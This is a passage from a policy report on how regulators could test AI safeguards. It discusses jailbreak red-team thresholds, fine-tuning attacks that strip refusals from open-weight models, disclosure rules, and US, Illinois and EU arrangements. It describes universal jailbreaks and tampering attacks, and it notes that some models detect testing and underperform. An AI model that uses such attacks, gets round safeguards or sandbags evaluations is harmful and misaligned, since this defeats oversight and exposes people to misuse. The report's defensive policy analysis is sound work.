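The test would catch most weak systems, but an assistant that took testers 2,000 hours on average to break would still fail about a quarter of the time. A shorter test would fail fewer good systems but pass more weak ones. At an assumed $200 an hour, the 600 hours would cost $120,000, or $480,000 a year if a company had to repeat the test every three months. A leading developer could easily afford this, but a start-up might not.

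The steady rate is also a simplification, because testers get faster as they learn about a defence. A pass would cover only the methods these testers knew.

Any fixed test also gives developers a reason to prepare only for that test. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to show that a good score on a fixed test can be poor evidence of robustness. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that the lack of shared tampering tests for open-weight models may encourage developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. The *Singapore Consensus* also warns that some models can detect when they are being tested and may then perform below their ability.

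A regulator could let testers choose their attacks after the developer has submitted the system. That would make the test harder to game, but two teams might reach different verdicts on the same assistant. It would help to test every system first against the same secret set of attacks, which the regulator replaces regularly, and then let people who know how the defence works attack it however they choose.

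Choosing the pass mark is harder than running the test. A pass mark set at a fixed number of hours would become too low as models became more useful to attackers. The rule would also need to limit wrongful refusals, because otherwise the chemistry company could pass with a model that refuses to discuss chemistry.

Regulators could set a minimum standard before solving all of this, starting with a requirement that no publicly known technique works as a universal jailbreak. Based on the results of Timm and colleagues, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have failed such a test, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 would have passed. The test is fairly cheap, and a company that failed could copy defences its competitors already used, though passing would not show that a model was safe.

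### Whether the standard would favour closed companies

Developers of open-weight models could object to such a law on four grounds:

1. Anyone who downloads a model can cheaply remove its refusals.
2. No open-weight model could therefore meet a standard for resistance to attack.
3. The law would then leave the market to companies that keep their weights private.
4. Society would lose more from this than it gained in safety.

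*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* supports much of this reasoning but does not reach the same conclusion. It comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and so has a commercial interest in the question.

It is well established that safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove. Hossain and colleagues made all 21 of the open-weight models they tested comply with harmful requests. Some open-weight models might still pass a legal robustness test. If the law counted only attacks that produced seriously harmful help, a model unable to give such help would pass even if its refusals were easy to remove. OpenAI made this kind of case for gpt-oss in 2025. A developer that had filtered dangerous knowledge out of the training data might also pass, and the *Singapore Consensus* calls careful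 selection of training data the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

The law would therefore mainly affect the most capable open-weight models. Their developers would be at a disadvantage, though partly because their models are easier to misuse than hosted models of equal ability. A law that required particular methods, such as account checks and monitoring, could be much less fair to them, because even a harmless open-weight model would fail.

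The loss could still be large. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists four broad benefits of open weights:

- Outsiders can inspect a model and check what its developer claims about it.
- Researchers can do work that needs direct access to the weights. The experiments on fine-tuning described earlier depended heavily on such access.
- People can adapt a model to their own needs. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and a small community can train one in its own language.
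- More companies and countries can take part in building AI and deciding how to use it.

The framework cites the view of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that these benefits may outweigh the added risk. The size of the benefits is hard to estimate. *Beyond the Binary* mentions a study predicting that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but that figure covers all open-source software, and the paper found few studies of open-weight AI.

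A national law would also do little about foreign models. If one country blocked its companies from releasing a dangerous model while an equally capable foreign one stayed available, attackers would use the foreign one. The law would prevent misuse only if the blocked model was better than the alternatives or if other countries adopted similar rules.

These are good reasons to limit a strict standard to models with dangerous abilities, but not to exempt open-weight models altogether. The framework itself says developers should set more conservative capability thresholds for action when a model is open-weight. *Beyond the Binary* proposes releasing a model in tiers, with wider access only as evidence of its safety accumulates. A developer who had to prove a model was safe could first give the weights to a few universities, although a leak would end the staged release.

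The full *TamperBench* search takes 360 trials per model, which is manageable for a model with 8 billion weights but expensive for one with hundreds of billions. A law could reduce this cost by requiring the full search only when a developer's first tests suggest that the altered model might be dangerous.

### The reporting gap for open-weight models

Developers could at least report what happens when someone tampers with their models. To see how many do, Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025, each from a different organisation. They also looked at image and video models commonly used to make deepfakes. The table counts the families whose documentation mentions each safety measure at all.

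| Measure | Language models (10) | Image and video models (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing what tampering can do | 1 | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Tracing copies and altered versions | 0 | 0 |

Of the ten model families, only gpt-oss had tampering tests. Developers of the other nine, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft, reported none. Z.AI also reported none for GLM-4.5, a year before it helped write a framework on the risks of open weights.

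A company may have run tests without publishing them, and Casper and colleagues warn against assuming that a company without a report has no safeguard. Their data end in October 2025 and cover popular models, so the table does not show what companies have done since or how every developer behaves. The count also leaves out the separate filters that several developers released for use with their models.

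Developers have little reason to publish the results of robustness tests. If one company reported that its safeguards failed after 50 training examples, a customer might choose a competitor that had reported nothing, even if the competitor's model was no better. This disadvantage would disappear if every developer had to run the same test and publish the result. Open-weight developers could comply with this rule even if they could not meet a robustness standard, because they would only have to report the result.

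Promises to test are not enough alone. According to *Beyond the Binary*, Meta published its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, which had not committed the company to publish one. One company can consider a model too dangerous to release while another freely publishes a similar model after very little testing.

### What a test adds to a promise

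Suppose the chemistry company promises "strong safeguards against weapons requests". Four additions would make the promise much more useful to an outsider:

- A stated threshold, such as no universal jailbreak in 600 hours of expert testing, makes it possible to tell whether the company has kept its promise.
- An outside tester reduces the need to trust the company's account of its own results.
- Publication lets customers, competitors and other researchers question the result.
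- A consequence for failure, such as a delayed launch or a fine, gives the company a reason to care about it.

Leaving one out can undermine the others. For instance, if the company can launch after a failed test without losing anything, customers can use the threshold only to judge how weak the assistant is. AISI's five steps for evaluating safeguards cover stated requirements, outside testing and publication, but AISI cannot penalise a company that ignores them.

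### Current voluntary and legal arrangements

AISI tests models with the developers' agreement and sets no general pass mark. It publishes some findings and shares others only with companies and certain government agencies. Its tests provide some of the best evidence of how well safeguards resist attack, but it cannot require a company to give it access.

The White House accord calls for companies to have internal controls, a team to check them, assessments by an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The outside assessor must examine whether the controls are "operating as intended". To judge this, one assessor might only confirm that the chemistry assistant's classifier is switched on, while another might hire a red team to attack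 it.

The signatories agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. These deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has set up the process, but they don't specify how hard its safeguards must be to bypass.

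A separate federal process began with an executive order of 2 June 2026. The order asks companies for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported in August that the government had kept the supporting framework private and that this annoyed smaller AI companies. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked the president to publish it. The framework might contain demanding tests, but while it is confidential, customers cannot tell which tests a model has passed, and small companies cannot prepare for them.

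Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of leading AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers catastrophic risks, the measures against them and the use of outside evaluators (bill summary in LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

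Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with its section on frameworks. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits that examine a model's risks and the measures against them. On the narrower reading, a company could pass with weak safeguards, because the auditor would check only whether it had kept its own promises. If one chemistry company promised 600 hours of red-teaming and another promised only "appropriate testing", the second could pass even if anyone could jailbreak its assistant in ten minutes.

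California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require published frameworks, but neither requires an audit. Two California bills from 2025 would have involved outsiders in other ways. As first proposed, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, who would then gain some protection from lawsuits. Those bodies would have written the standards, so the bill itself set no level of robustness. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct, but it did not specify what a safeguard must withstand.

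The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence from attacks. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must carry out and document adversarial testing and reduce serious risks. The Act's exemptions for open models do not apply to them. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements, calls for safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. But companies define their own criteria for acceptable risk, so there is no common number of hours or attempts that safeguards must withstand.

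Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, order companies to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't have to follow the Code, but if they don't, they must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

| | Threshold | Outside tester | Publication | Consequence of failure |
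|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI testing | None in general | Government experts, if the company agrees | Some results | None in law |
| White House accord | None in common | Auditor or evaluator hired by the company | Not among the four commitments | None in law |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company's own framework | Independent auditor each year from 2028 | Summary of the audit | Legal penalties |
| EU AI Act with the Code | The company's own criteria, open to official challenge | External evaluators, with exceptions, and the Commission | Summaries where necessary | Fines, restriction or withdrawal |

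None of these arrangements sets a common threshold for robustness. The EU rules require companies to attack their own models and keep the results, while the state laws mainly require them to publish a policy and follow it. A company may well promise serious red-teaming in its policy, and an Illinois auditor would then check that it took place, but the company decides how much testing to promise.

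### Who picks and pays the tester

Under the Illinois law, the developer hires and pays its auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the auditor gets access to unredacted material. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts, but an auditor who fails a client may still lose next year's contract.

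Choosing the auditor gives the developer an advantage even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five firms use different methods, and each has a 20% chance of passing a weak safeguard. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A developer that could learn in advance which firm was most lenient would probably get a clean report. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a fee on all developers.

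In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticises the White House accord for not specifying who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might test controls it had helped design, or accept a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods and face independent review. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so it could gain from stricter rules on who may do them. That is a reason to examine her proposed qualifications carefully, but anyone can check that the accord's commitments lack these definitions.

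Desai also points out that understanding how models behave and auditing a company take different skills. A serious assessment of the chemistry assistant would need both, because a red-teamer might find a jailbreak without noticing that nobody reads the company's misuse alerts, while an auditor might check every alert without knowing how to bypass the classifier.

Government testers do not depend on a developer for their next contract. After joining AISI, Ian Hogarth, a co-founder who now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. But AISI needs the companies' cooperation to get early access, which may make it reluctant to embarrass them. It also has to compete with them for staff. It pays most of its experts up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down packages worth millions. The British government has backed AISI with £360 million, while the equivalent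 American body will receive about $10 million in 2026.

### Publishing results without helping attackers

A published result is most convincing when readers can repeat the test, but repeating it may require the text that bypasses the safeguard. For a hosted model, testers can give the details to the developer first and publish them after a fix. They also need to warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. If they wait for every company to fix it, one slow company could delay publication indefinitely, so a deadline would help.

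A published result is useless if it gives too little detail. Illinois requires developers to publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit within 30 days. The chemistry company could perhaps comply by announcing that an auditor had found its framework satisfactory. Customers would learn more if the company had to state which version was tested, what access the testers had, how many hours they spent, how many attempts they made, how many harmful requests were answered and how often the system wrongly refused requests. The company could publish all of this without revealing how to carry out the attack.

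Testers could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full record, so they could show later that they had not changed it. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing useful about the attack but would no longer match if anyone altered the record. An independent reviewer could examine the record in the meantime, and the public could check it against the fingerprint once it was safe to publish.

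Publishing the details of an attack on an open-weight model may never become safe, because downloaded copies keep the weakness. Fine-tuning attacks are so well known that reporting how many updates one took reveals very little. The exact training data and settings are more sensitive when an attack is new and needs far fewer resources. Testers can tell the developer and share the test record with vetted researchers, but this is most useful before the developer releases the weights.
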